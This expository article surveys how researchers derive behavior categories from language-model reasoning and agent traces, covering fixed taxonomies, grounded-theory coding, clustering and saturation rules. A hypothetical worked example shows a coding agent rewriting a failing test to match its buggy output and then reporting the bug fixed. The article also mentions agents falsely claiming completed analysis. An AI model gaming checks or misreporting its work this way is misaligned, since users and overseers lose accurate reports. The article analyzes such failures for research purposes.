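# Deriving behavior categories from the reasoning and tool-use traces of language models

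## Fixed and induced categories: the background

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Many also work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, read the results and continue. The full record of one such run is called a trace. Benchmark scores show whether a model solved a problem, and researchers read traces to find out how. To compare thousands of traces, they divide each one into segments (a sentence, a span of text or one agent step) and assign each segment a category from a list of behaviors.

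Researchers can write a list of behavior categories before they look at the traces, which gives fixed, or top-down, categories, or derive it from the traces under study, which gives induced, or bottom-up, categories. Social scientists have induced categories from their data by hand since the 1960s. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used language models to do this.

### What a trace contains

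A reasoning trace is mostly ordinary prose. On a mathematics problem, the model might restate the question, recall a formula, calculate, doubt the result, try another route and finally give an answer. These texts get long. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split traces into units of a sentence or less and counted about 456 per problem when the model QwQ-32B worked on AIME, a mathematics competition.

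A tool-use trace mixes the model's written reasoning with actions and their results. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists planning, actions, observations and revisions as its parts, and a single run can last hundreds of steps. The observations (an error message, a web page, the output of a test) come from outside the model, and without them a reader often can't tell whether the next action made sense.

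Developers train many of these models with reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. Since the reward depends very little on how the model reached its answer, any habit that tends to precede a correct answer can become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

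In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Around step 30 of 250, the responses became much longer and more accurate. Later in training, the model largely stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until one worked. Neither change was specifically rewarded. The second change makes traces harder to label, because the model still checked its candidates but no longer put the checking into words.

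### Counting from a fixed list

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to explain a gap. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy under this training, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, stalled near 30%. They chose four behaviors in advance:

- **Verification:** the systematic checking of intermediate results ("Let's verify this result by...").
- **Backtracking:** the explicit revision of an approach after an error turns up ("This approach won't work because...").
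- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into manageable steps ("To solve this, we first need to...").
- **Backward chaining:** working from the desired outcome back toward the starting point ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...").

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct occurrences of each behavior in every trace, using four separate prompts with examples. Qwen showed more of all four behaviors than Llama before training. After fine-tuning on example solutions that contained the behaviors, Llama caught up with Qwen under the same reinforcement learning, even when the example solutions were wrong. Fine-tuning on filler text of the same length had no such effect.

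Getting this much from four categories depended on keeping them fixed. The experiment compares the same quantities across two models and across training, which would be impossible if the categories shifted. This approach is familiar in sociology. Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, described it as the procedure of analysts who want to test a hypothesis. They code all the relevant data first, then analyze the result.

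A fixed list can only count the behaviors on it, which is a problem when the researcher has no hypothesis yet. Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviors partly because they are easy to identify, and they state that the set is not exhaustive; it omits making analogies, for example. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, object that such lists bias an analysis toward the researchers' own theories and miss unexpected behavior. They give the example of text-only models that, when answering chemistry questions, sometimes "visualize" a molecule by writing out its structural formula to inspect the bonds. None of the four counts would single out this behavior. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, raise a similar objection, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) adds that earlier taxonomies describe what models do well and do not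 emphasize failures.

Fixed lists also draw category boundaries in different places. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, label traces with six levels of thinking from education research. They label repeating a question word for word as "Remembering" and paraphrasing it as "Understanding". Both count as "Reading" in Schoenfeld's Episode Theory, a scheme for mathematical problem solving that other groups apply to traces. A borrowed list can also include a category that rarely applies to the data. "Creating", one of the six levels, covers less than 1% of the steps in every model Zoumpoulidi et al. examined, though the choice of problems may explain that, as they suggest.

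The objection is easy to overstate, though. *ReasoningFlow* also uses a fixed scheme, with 8 labels for units and 14 for the relations between them, and it revealed a pattern that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues say earlier work had overlooked. Models check and repair single steps mid-reasoning about 19 times per trace, and check a finished answer about 6 times. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues say Gandhi and colleagues looked only at finished answers. That seems a little unfair, since the older definition of verification explicitly covers intermediate results, though Gandhi and colleagues counted both kinds of check together. People found the distinction by writing a more detailed list of categories, without machine induction.

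### Grounded theory

The inductive alternative takes its name, grounded theory, and its vocabulary from sociology. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), Glaser and Strauss argued that their field had concentrated on testing theories and neglected how to discover them from data. Their method builds categories from the material, such as interviews and field notes.

The work begins with open coding, in which the analyst attaches a short descriptive label to each passage that seems to matter, without a prior list of labels. Axial coding then groups these labels into broader categories and relates the categories to each other, for example as cause and consequence. Throughout, the analyst compares new passages with the existing categories and revises the categories where they don't fit. The last stage, theoretical coding, combines the categories into one account of the phenomenon. The codebook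 lists the categories and defines them so that another reader can apply them.

The analyst stops at saturation, the point at which new material no longer adds new categories. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four distinct approaches to the concept and inconsistencies in how researchers use it. Saturation also depends on how finely the coder divides the material. Someone who sorts everything into "good step" and "bad step" can reach saturation after two passages. When a computer program does the coding, saturation has to become a numerical stopping rule, and Lu and colleagues, who automate the whole procedure, concede that their rule is not identical to the original idea.

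Glaser (2004) complained that researchers adopted the terminology of grounded theory but applied only selected parts of the method. The complaint fits much of the work on traces. Chen and colleagues, for instance, draw on inductive coding to produce a list of distinguishing features, without developing a theory. That is probably harmless for someone who only needs a good codebook, but the name "grounded theory" shouldn't by itself give the codebook any authority.

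### MAST, a codebook made by hand

Automated systems that derive categories imitate MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from traces of systems in which several language-model agents work together, for example as programmer and reviewer in a simulated software company.

Six experts studied 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five such systems. They open-coded the failures they saw, compared them across systems, wrote memos and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces. This took each expert over 20 hours. To refine the definitions, three annotators then independently labeled five traces with the draft taxonomy, met to settle their disagreements, and added, merged, removed or reworded categories accordingly. They did this three times and spent about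 ten hours resolving disagreements.

The result has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues report how common each mode is across 1,642 traces. Their figures add up to about 100%, so they are apparently shares of all labeled failures. The group totals are as follows.

| Group | Modes | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 5 | 44% | Repeating finished steps; not recognizing when to stop |
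| Inter-agent misalignment | 6 | 32% | Withholding information; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 3 | 24% | Ending too early; checking incorrectly or not at all |

To measure how well the annotators agreed, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters labelers when one answer dominates: if a failure is absent from nine traces in ten, two people who always answer "absent" will agree perfectly without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

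$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, and people who applied the finished taxonomy to two systems outside the original set reached 0.79. The team used OpenAI's o1 to label the rest. Without worked examples in its prompt, o1 matched the human labels 89% of the time, a kappa of only 0.58. With examples it matched 94%, a kappa of 0.77. Solving the kappa formula for $p_e$ gives about 0.74 in both cases, so o1 and the humans would have agreed on roughly three quarters of the labels by chance.

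These figures show that people, and to a lesser degree a model, can apply the 14 definitions consistently. They don't show that six other experts, given the same 150 traces and no draft, would have produced the same 14 categories. Nobody ran that experiment for MAST, and it would need other measures of agreement, since two independently made lists have no labels in common. A high kappa also doesn't mean that a category captures anything deep. A category such as "the sentence begins with the word *wait*" would score close to 1. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report 0.89 between two human annotators for levels taken from education research, not derived from traces.

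### Embeddings and clustering

Hand coding 150 traces took more than 120 expert hours, so coding thousands by hand is impractical. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) points out that reading by hand is also subjective and can miss patterns that are subtle or spread thinly over many traces. One remedy is to have a language model read and code the traces. Another is to use geometric methods for part of the sorting.

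An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text. The model that produces embeddings is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure how far apart two texts are by cosine distance, which is 0 when their vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby vectors. In hierarchical clustering, every text starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until it reaches a stopping point set by the researcher.

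Lee, Kim and colleagues applied this method to 4,057 short descriptions of contrasting reasoning strategies, which a language model had written from traces. They clustered and grouped the descriptions into six dimensions, such as whether a response works top-down or bottom-up.

An embedding reflects a text's topic, tone and format as well as the strategy it expresses. "Let me double-check the bond angle" may well lie closer to other sentences about chemistry than to "That total looks off, so I'll add it up again", although both sentences introduce a check. The texts in a cluster resemble each other in some respect, but someone still has to work out what they share.

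### One trace, coded twice

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails an automated test because it misreads dates. The table labels each of the agent's six steps first with the four behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues and then with open codes of two to five words, the length that Lu and colleagues prescribe for their system.

| Step | What the agent does | Fixed behavior | Open code |
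|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes that it will reproduce the error, find the cause and then repair it; runs the tests and sees one fail | Subgoal setting | Reproduces failure first |
| 2 | Opens the program and finds a line that assumes the month comes before the day | None | Reads code for cause |
| 3 | Swaps the order and runs the tests again; two other tests now fail | Verification | Fixes one, breaks two |
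| 4 | Writes "This approach won't work" and restores the original line | Backtracking | Undoes edit after failures |
| 5 | Opens the test file and changes the expected date to the wrong one that the program produces | None | Rewrites test to pass |
| 6 | Runs the tests, sees them all pass and reports that the bug is fixed | Verification | Reports success on altered test |

The bug is still there, and the step that hid it has no label under the fixed categories. The labels they do assign are two verifications, one backtrack, one subgoal and no backward chaining, which makes the agent look like a careful problem solver. The last "verification" fits the definition because the agent did run a check, but it had just tampered with that check. Gandhi and colleagues wrote their categories for number puzzles and mathematics, where a model has no test file to edit. Fixed lists usually end up being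 applied to settings their makers did not have in mind.

The open codes show the tampering immediately, but the six steps have six different codes, so there is nothing to count or to compare with another model's trace. The open codes also obscure the fact that steps 3 and 6 both run the tests, which is clear from the fixed label. The codes also depend on the coder's judgment. Tests are sometimes wrong, so a more charitable coder might have called step 5 "updates test expectation", which would have left the problem nearly as invisible as before. Axial coding over many traces could repair some of this, for instance by grouping steps 5 and 6 with similar incidents under "satisfies the check without doing the task", but whether it does depends on the other traces and on who does the grouping.

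A case for induced categories therefore has to answer three questions.

The induced category "Undoes edit after failures" is backtracking under another name, but "Rewrites test to pass" is new, with no counterpart among the four existing categories. A codebook full of renamings like the first would take a lot of work to recover a list that already existed.

A category can track an agent's method or only its style of wording. Suppose the agent had restored the line in step 4 without writing anything, much as Qwen kept checking its sums without saying so. A category that tracks the method would still apply, but one that tracks the phrase "This approach won't work" would disappear from the record, suggesting a change in behavior when only the wording had changed.

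Another question is whether the categories recur in a second run with a different proposing model or a different sample of traces. If that run classifies step 5 as routine test maintenance, which of the two codebooks should we trust?

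## How categories are built from written reasoning

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 derive categories from written reasoning without tool calls. The CoT Encyclopedia (Lee, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) clusters contrasts that a language model proposes. LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), by Chen and colleagues, collects differences between two models until a classifier can tell their traces apart. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) clusters the opening words of sentences. For *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) had a model label reasoning steps freely, then merged the labels by hand.

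Each system divides the work differently between language models, conventional algorithms and the researchers themselves.

| System | Source of the raw labels | Grouping | Number of categories | Labeling of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Encyclopedia | GPT-4o describes single responses | Hierarchical clustering | Silhouette score | GPT-4o |
| LOT | Llama-3.3-70B compares two models' traces | None; the list only grows | Stopping rule | Llama-3.3-70B |
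| ReasonOps | A program counts sentence openings | K-means clustering | Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Dictionary lookup |
| Step-Tagging | GPT-4o-mini labels steps | The researchers | The researchers | GPT-4o-mini, then small classifiers |

### The CoT Encyclopedia

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. Lee, Kim and colleagues started with responses from three reasoning models to questions from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). They gave GPT-4o one response at a time and prompted it for several criteria that distinguish reasoning strategies, each with a descriptive name and two contrasting patterns.

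One of the physics questions is about the speed of light through moving glass, as measured in the laboratory. The response derived the same formula in two ways, and one of the seven criteria GPT-4o proposed for it was "Validation Strategy (Cross-Verification vs. Single-Source Verification)". The response is a clear case of cross-verification. GPT-4o was given no example of single-source verification, but added it because the prompt required an opposite. So the traces often account for only half of a criterion, and the other half comes from GPT-4o's general idea of how reasoning can vary.

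A program then joins the name and the two patterns into one string, and an embedding model turns the string into a vector. This vector represents GPT-4o's description, not the trace itself, so the trace's surface style (habits of wording, format and length), such as frequent use of "wait" and "hmm", doesn't directly affect the clustering. GPT-4o's own wording habits can still affect it.

Hierarchical clustering then merges similar criteria. It needs a rule, the linkage, for the distance between two groups. Average linkage takes the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group:

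$$d(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y} d(x,y)$$

Take four criteria. GPT-4o really did propose A, B and D, while C and all the distances are fictitious.

- A: Problem Decomposition (stepwise breakdown vs. holistic assessment)
- B: Problem Fragmentation (deconstruction vs. holistic approach)
- C: Order of Work (step-by-step vs. outcome-first)
- D: Validation Strategy (cross-verification vs. single-source verification)

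Suppose A and B are 0.10 apart in cosine distance, A and C 0.20, and B and C 0.25, while D is at least 0.60 from each of the others. The algorithm stops when no two groups are closer than 0.40. It first merges A and B, the closest pair. The average distance from {A, B} to C is (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225, so C joins them. D is at least 0.60 from this group, so the merging ends with {A, B, C} and {D}.

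Lee, Kim and colleagues represent each group by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. The total is 0.30 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for C, so A is the medoid and "Problem Decomposition" now represents all three.

For the same traces, the number of categories depends heavily on the cutoff and also on the linkage. With a cutoff of 0.21 instead of 0.40, C would stay separate and there would be three categories. If the linkage used the closest pair instead of the average, C would join even at 0.21, because it is only 0.20 from A.

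Lee, Kim and colleagues don't name their linkage, and they set no cutoff. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score. It compares $a$, an item's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster, with $b$, its mean distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An item's silhouette score is close to 1 when the item lies much nearer to its own cluster than to any other. An item alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. If D is exactly 0.60 from each of the others, the average score in the example is about 0.52 for two clusters and 0.28 for three, so the silhouette score also favors {A, B, C} and {D}.

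For the 4,057 real criteria, it favored six clusters. Their medoids are Analytical Perspective (top-down or bottom-up), Scope of Approach (focused or broad), Reasoning Type (inductive or deductive), Idea Development (sequential or parallel), Verification Focus (data-driven or hypothesis-driven) and Clarification Approach (iterative or immediate).

On average, each of these stands for about 676 criteria. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried three alternatives to the medoid to check how much the choice of representative matters. Five of the six names stayed the same. The sixth, Clarification Approach, became "computation style" under one alternative and "clarity on steps" under another. These three names seem to describe different things, which suggests that the cluster groups different kinds of criteria.

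Next, GPT-4o writes a rubric for each category, with definitions, distinguishing characteristics and two short examples of each pattern. Its prompt contains only the medoid's name and two patterns, without the other criteria in the cluster or any traces, so it has to invent the examples. Finally, it compares every response with every rubric and picks one of the two patterns. A response that tries a top-down plan, fails and then works up from small cases still gets a single label for Analytical Perspective. With six categories of two patterns each, the system can distinguish at most 64 reasoning profiles.

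Most of the six contrasts could appear in a textbook on problem solving, and GPT-4o could probably have listed them without reading any traces. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran the pipeline again on two older Qwen models that had no training in long reasoning, and it produced five of the same six names. On two safety benchmarks, it produced seven criteria, of which only Idea Development was among the original six. The researchers conclude that the benchmark influences the criteria more than the model does. The names may have recurred because the models reason alike, or because GPT-4o describes any worked answer to a science question in roughly these terms. Running the pipeline on solutions written by people would help distinguish between these explanations.

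### LOT

Chen and colleagues' system always compares the traces of two reasoning models that answered the same questions, and never describes a single trace on its own. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reads all the traces. The system gives it only neutral codenames for the two models, such as "Omelet", so that it can't rely on prior knowledge of them.

1. Llama reads one trace from A and one from B on the same question, with their codenames attached. It lists features that distinguish them, each with a name, a definition and an example.
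2. Llama annotates a batch of other trace pairs with these features.
3. A program fits a logistic classifier, which predicts from the annotations whether A or B wrote a trace.
4. Llama annotates a further pair, and the classifier predicts who wrote each trace. If it is right, the pair joins the training data and this step repeats with a newly fitted classifier.
5. If it is wrong, Llama sees the pair with the correct codenames and proposes additional features. It then annotates 40 more pairs with the longer list, and the loop returns to step 3.

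The loop stops after 20 consecutive iterations without a change to the list, or once it has used twice as many samples as the training set contains.

The classifier is the only part that learns from the whole collection. It computes

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_mx_m)}}$$

where $x_i$ records feature $i$ in the trace and the weight $w_i$ expresses how strongly that feature points to A. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of record. In one, $x_i$ is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the trace and 0 if it does not. In the other, Llama labels the trace sentence by sentence, and the record reflects how often each feature occurs. For this second version, the prompt also accepts features that both models show but one shows more often.

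A comparison on MATH-500 shows why the loop needs more than one feature. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a model specialized in programming, wrote a Python function to solve the math problem in 20% of cases. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in 2%, and only to interpret diagrams supplied as code. A Python solution is therefore strong evidence that a trace came from Seed-Coder, but 80% of Seed-Coder's traces don't contain one. The classifier will get some of those wrong, and each error prompts Llama to search for another feature.

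LOT responds to every error by adding features, even when the error arose because Llama missed a feature already on the list or because a definition was vague. The prompt tells Llama not to add near-duplicates, but the loop has no step for repairing or removing a definition. Older traces also lack annotations for features added later. In the presence version, the program fills these gaps with zeros, as though Llama had checked for the features and not found them. To limit the effect of this, Chen and colleagues use the gap-filled data only for training and base their descriptions of the models on separate test traces.

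The cap on samples matters for small benchmarks. The AIME set has 60 questions, of which 45 are for training, so the cap is 90. If every annotated pair counts toward the cap, batches of 40 leave room for only one or two rounds of new features. The AIME taxonomy would then consist mostly of features Llama identified in its first few comparisons.

Llama also gets some guidance about what to look for. Its list of features is empty at first, but the prompt includes the four fixed categories of Gandhi and colleagues as examples of reasoning behaviors. Llama is told to treat them only as guidelines, but naming them presumably makes them more likely to appear in the list.

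Even so, LOT does find behaviors that a researcher with human problem solving in mind would be unlikely to list. On a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python programs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked whether its answer was in the required format. Its reasoning included several reminders to put the answer between the right tags and add no other words. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from outcome-based training, in which a program has to extract the final answer before it can reward it, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns no reward.

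### ReasonOps

In ReasonOps, no language model proposes the categories. Lee, Queen and Zou collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on 8 benchmarks. They assume that models tend to announce what they are about to do, with phrases such as "let me check" or "wait, no". A program takes the first three words of every sentence and keeps an opening if it passes three filters:

- It appears in at least 100 traces.
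- Those traces come from at least three benchmarks.
- All three words are among the 2,000 most frequent in the collection.

The filters remove one-off phrases, phrases tied to one kind of question, and technical language such as "the double bond". They leave 5,464 openings. Every sentence with one of these openings starts a new segment, which continues until the next such sentence.

A small embedding model turns only the opening of each sentence into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into K groups. K-means places K centers among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on where the centers start, so Lee, Queen and Zou restarted the algorithm 30 times.

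K-means requires researchers to set K, the number of clusters. For each K from 6 to 11, Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label held-out segments and measured its agreement with the clusters using Cohen's kappa.

| K | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |

They chose seven clusters. Kappa falls at eight and rises again at nine, so part of the variation is probably noise, and a different judge or sample might have led them to choose nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently also named the clusters, using the 12 most common openings and five example segments from each. The method therefore favors groups that a language model can easily name and then recognize by that name. That is sensible for a codebook, but it means the choice of seven depends partly on the judge.

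Lee, Queen and Zou call the resulting categories operators.

| Operator | Typical openings | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" | Starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Refers to given facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | Draws a conclusion |
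| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "so perhaps" | Considers a possibility |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | States a necessary condition |

Once the clusters exist, labeling a trace takes less than a millisecond, because a program only has to look up each opening in a dictionary. ReasonOps therefore needs by far the least computation of the four systems to apply. The drawback is that the lookup ignores what the sentences mean. Lee, Queen and Zou print a labeled trace in which a model looks for the integer roots of a polynomial. The sentence "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labeled Hypothesizing, although it is a deduction from a theorem. The conclusion of the whole trace, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2", has an opening that differs only in its third word,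 but it is labeled Qualifying.

Comparing schemes by category name can also mislead. For Gandhi and colleagues, backtracking meant revising an approach after an error. Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine 1,294 segments from GPQA that ReasonOps labels Backtracking, in the context of the full traces. Claude classified 85.4% as rechecking a single calculation or fact, 12.8% as reopening one part of the problem, and only 1.6% as abandoning the strategy. Much of what ReasonOps labels Backtracking would therefore count as verification in Gandhi and colleagues' scheme, while ReasonOps puts openings such as "let me verify" under Initiating.

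### Step-Tagging

Belkhiter and colleagues needed categories so that they could follow a model's reasoning as it appears and stop it after a certain number of steps of one type, such as verification. They split 100 traces on MATH500 problems into 6,897 steps at line breaks. They then gave GPT-4o-mini each trace as a numbered list of steps and asked it to identify the different types of step and suggest labels for them. The prompt gave no example labels, so this was almost pure open coding. GPT-4o-mini produced 162 different labels for the traces of one model and 179 for those of the other.

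The researchers then read the labels and merged those that seemed to mean the same thing, which left 13 step types. Some merges are uncontroversial, such as putting "Final Evaluation" and "Final Calculation" into Final Answer. Others involve more judgment. "Plan of Action" went into Self-Talk, so planning is hard to recover from the final list. "Confirmation" went into Verification for traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but into Self-Talk for traces from QwQ-32B. This may be because the same label can describe different steps in different traces, but a second person with the same labels could easily have sorted them differently.

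Belkhiter and colleagues tested how consistently language models apply the 13 types, but not whether another person would have made the same merges. They say the list is adequate for their purpose but might not be optimal. That standard is reasonable for stopping a model early, because a category only has to mark a useful stopping point, which it can do even if its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

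Once the list is fixed, GPT-4o-mini assigns one of the types to each step. It takes about 0.85 seconds per step, and an AIME trace has about 469 steps, so labeling one trace takes between six and seven minutes, which is too slow for live monitoring. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini's labels to train small classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Each classifier predicts whether a step belongs to one particular type.

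### What each design can find

LOT can only find differences between models. For example, both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have the habit of "visualizing" molecules that Chen and colleagues observed, but Qwen3-32B does it more often, so the habit helps tell them apart. If both models had done it equally often, it would not have belonged on Llama's list. A taxonomy from LOT is therefore a poor guide to what a model usually does, since the most common behaviors may be ones both models share.

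The list may not cover all the differences between the two models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any set of features that separates the models is enough to end the training. For example, if one model began every trace with the same odd phrase, the classifier would make no more mistakes once that phrase was on the list, and the loop could stop before Llama had identified any differences in how the models solve problems.

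ReasonOps can detect behavior that models share, because it pools the traces of all 12 models, but it misses any move without a common opening phrase. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, still checked its candidates after it stopped announcing the checks and just tried one combination after another. ReasonOps would assign those checks to whatever segment was under way. It would also miss the drawing of molecules. An opening with chemical terms fails the vocabulary filter, and a more ordinary one, such as "let me draw", would probably be grouped under Initiating with the other "let me" phrases.

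In the CoT Encyclopedia, GPT-4o reads entire responses and could detect both silent checks and drawings. Its 4,057 criteria may well include some that describe such behaviors. But a criterion reaches the final list only if it lies at the center of a cluster with several hundred members, and a criterion for an unusual behavior is unlikely to be there. This is a serious drawback for a method whose main appeal is that it might reveal unexpected behavior.

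Merging labels by hand avoids this problem because a person can keep a rare label. Heuristics, one of the 13 types in Step-Tagging, covers less than 1.5% of the steps. But someone has to recognize that a rare label is worth keeping, and nobody is likely to read every label when there are thousands instead of a few hundred.

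## How categories are built from tool-use traces

A segment of a tool-use trace usually contains an action, its arguments (such as a search term and a folder), and the result the tool returned. Many segments contain no written reasoning.

### Actions, arguments and results

The tool's result is often by far the longest part of a segment. An agent may need one line to open a file and get 800 lines of code back, so an embedding of the whole segment mostly reflects what is in the file. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a system for analyzing very large collections of agent runs, lists long code blocks among the things that make steps hard to cluster. In a demonstration of the system, Dar treats only the reasoning and the call as the text of a step and stores the result separately. This helps, but the call's arguments also contain code when the agent edits a file.

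Another remedy is to clean the log first. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite logged outputs as plain sentences, then extracted and clustered features. This removes brackets and field names, but the clusters then depend partly on what the rewriting model kept.

Tool-use traces also let a coder compare what a model says it will do with the call it makes next. In a text-only trace, "let me verify this" is followed by more text from the same model, and it can be hard to tell whether any checking took place. One of the categories that Lu and colleagues derived is "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. A method that relies on wording would probably count the announcement as a real change of plan.

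The returned results allow a similar check. Dar describes a category of steps in which a search failed and the agent then wrote, "I have completed the analysis and confirmed the vulnerability". But an empty search can be useful. The agents in this demonstration were judging warnings about possible security flaws in code. After a failed lookup, three of the four agents became less likely to call the code vulnerable, and only when the warning was false. The same sequence of events can therefore be a mistake or a sensible inference, and a category's definition needs to distinguish the two.

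### Coding in rounds until little is new

AutoTraceGT, a system by Lu and colleagues, closely follows the stages of grounded theory. It divides the work among language models in four roles: open coder, axial coder, codebook manager and theoretical coder.

Each round starts with 30 randomly chosen traces. The open coder reads each trace in chunks of 50 messages, because a long trace may not fit into the model's input, and passes a short memo from one chunk to the next. It decides how to divide each chunk into segments, starting a new one where the kind of behavior changes, so a segment can be one step or many. For each segment, it records the step numbers, a code of two to five words, a verbatim quotation of at most three lines as evidence, and a memo about anything uncertain.

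Lu and colleagues want codes that name a kind of behavior, not an action. In their prompt, they use "requests directory listing repeatedly" as an example of a bad code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" as an example of a good one. They forbid words such as "agent", "tool call" and "hallucination", and tell the model to rewrite any code it could have written before reading the log.

That last rule is hard to follow. The prompt also calls for codes general enough to suit many different kinds of systems, and anyone could have written another of its good examples, "persists without adjusting strategy", in advance. Banning the vocabulary of AI research doesn't remove the expectations behind it either. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, AutoTraceGT's final theory centered on "persistent repetition without adaptation", which is very close to the prompt's example.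 This could be a coincidence, since agents often repeat themselves. Lu and colleagues also obtained similar codebooks on another benchmark after they changed the examples.

The axial coder then groups the codes from all 30 traces into categories, working from the codes and memos without rereading the traces. For instance, it might put "orients by scanning" and "maps workspace before acting" under "initial spatial orientation". It also receives each run's outcome and notes whether each category occurs in failed runs, successful runs or both. Codes that fit no category go on a separate list, so the axial coder doesn't have to force them into one.

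The manager compares each new category with the existing codebook. It can add the category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem. By default, it merges whenever a compatible category exists. It logs every decision with a reason.

The log shows how a category developed. On traces from SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, the manager added the category "edit application errors" to the first version of the codebook, with 9 supporting codes. By the tenth version, the manager had merged ten more proposals into the category, which then had 84 supporting codes, including edits to the wrong file, duplicated lines, broken indentation and misuse of the editing tool.

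This category looks too broad. Lu and colleagues propose a good test, though for a different purpose, which is that two descriptions refer to the same failure if a fix for one would also fix the other. An automatic indentation check would not help an agent that edits the wrong file, so by this test they are different failures. When Lu and colleagues reran the later stages on SWE-agent traces with a prompt that didn't favor merging, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. The overall content was similar, but anyone who needs fine distinctions should probably read the merge log as well as the final list.

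### The saturation rule

AutoTraceGT stops when the manager has added few categories for several rounds in a row. If $a_t$ is the number of categories added in round $t$, $\epsilon$ is the threshold and the window is two rounds, the rule is

$$a_t<\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad a_{t-1}<\epsilon$$

Suppose the manager adds 9, 4, 1 and 0 categories in the first four rounds, and the threshold is 2.

| Round | Categories added | Fewer than 2? | Two such rounds in a row? |
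|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No | No |
| 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes, so coding stops |

The window keeps one quiet round from ending the process. Round 3 might have been quiet only because its 30 traces happened to be easy.

In their experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the count with the share of the manager's actions in a round that are additions. Coding stops when this share is below 0.2 for two rounds. If the manager in the example takes 12 actions per round, the shares are 0.75, 0.33, 0.08 and 0, and coding still stops after round 4. With 30 actions per round, the shares are 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 and 0, and coding stops after round 3, although the manager added four categories in round 2. A manager that logs more merges and confirmations will therefore reach "saturation" sooner with the same additions.

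Lu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 because it was the smallest value that let every dataset finish within a reasonable budget. Most runs end well below it. Across 12 runs on SWE-agent traces, the median share of additions in the last round was 0.056, and the highest was 0.167, or about one action in six. With a threshold of 0.10, GPT-4.1-mini had to process seven more batches on average.

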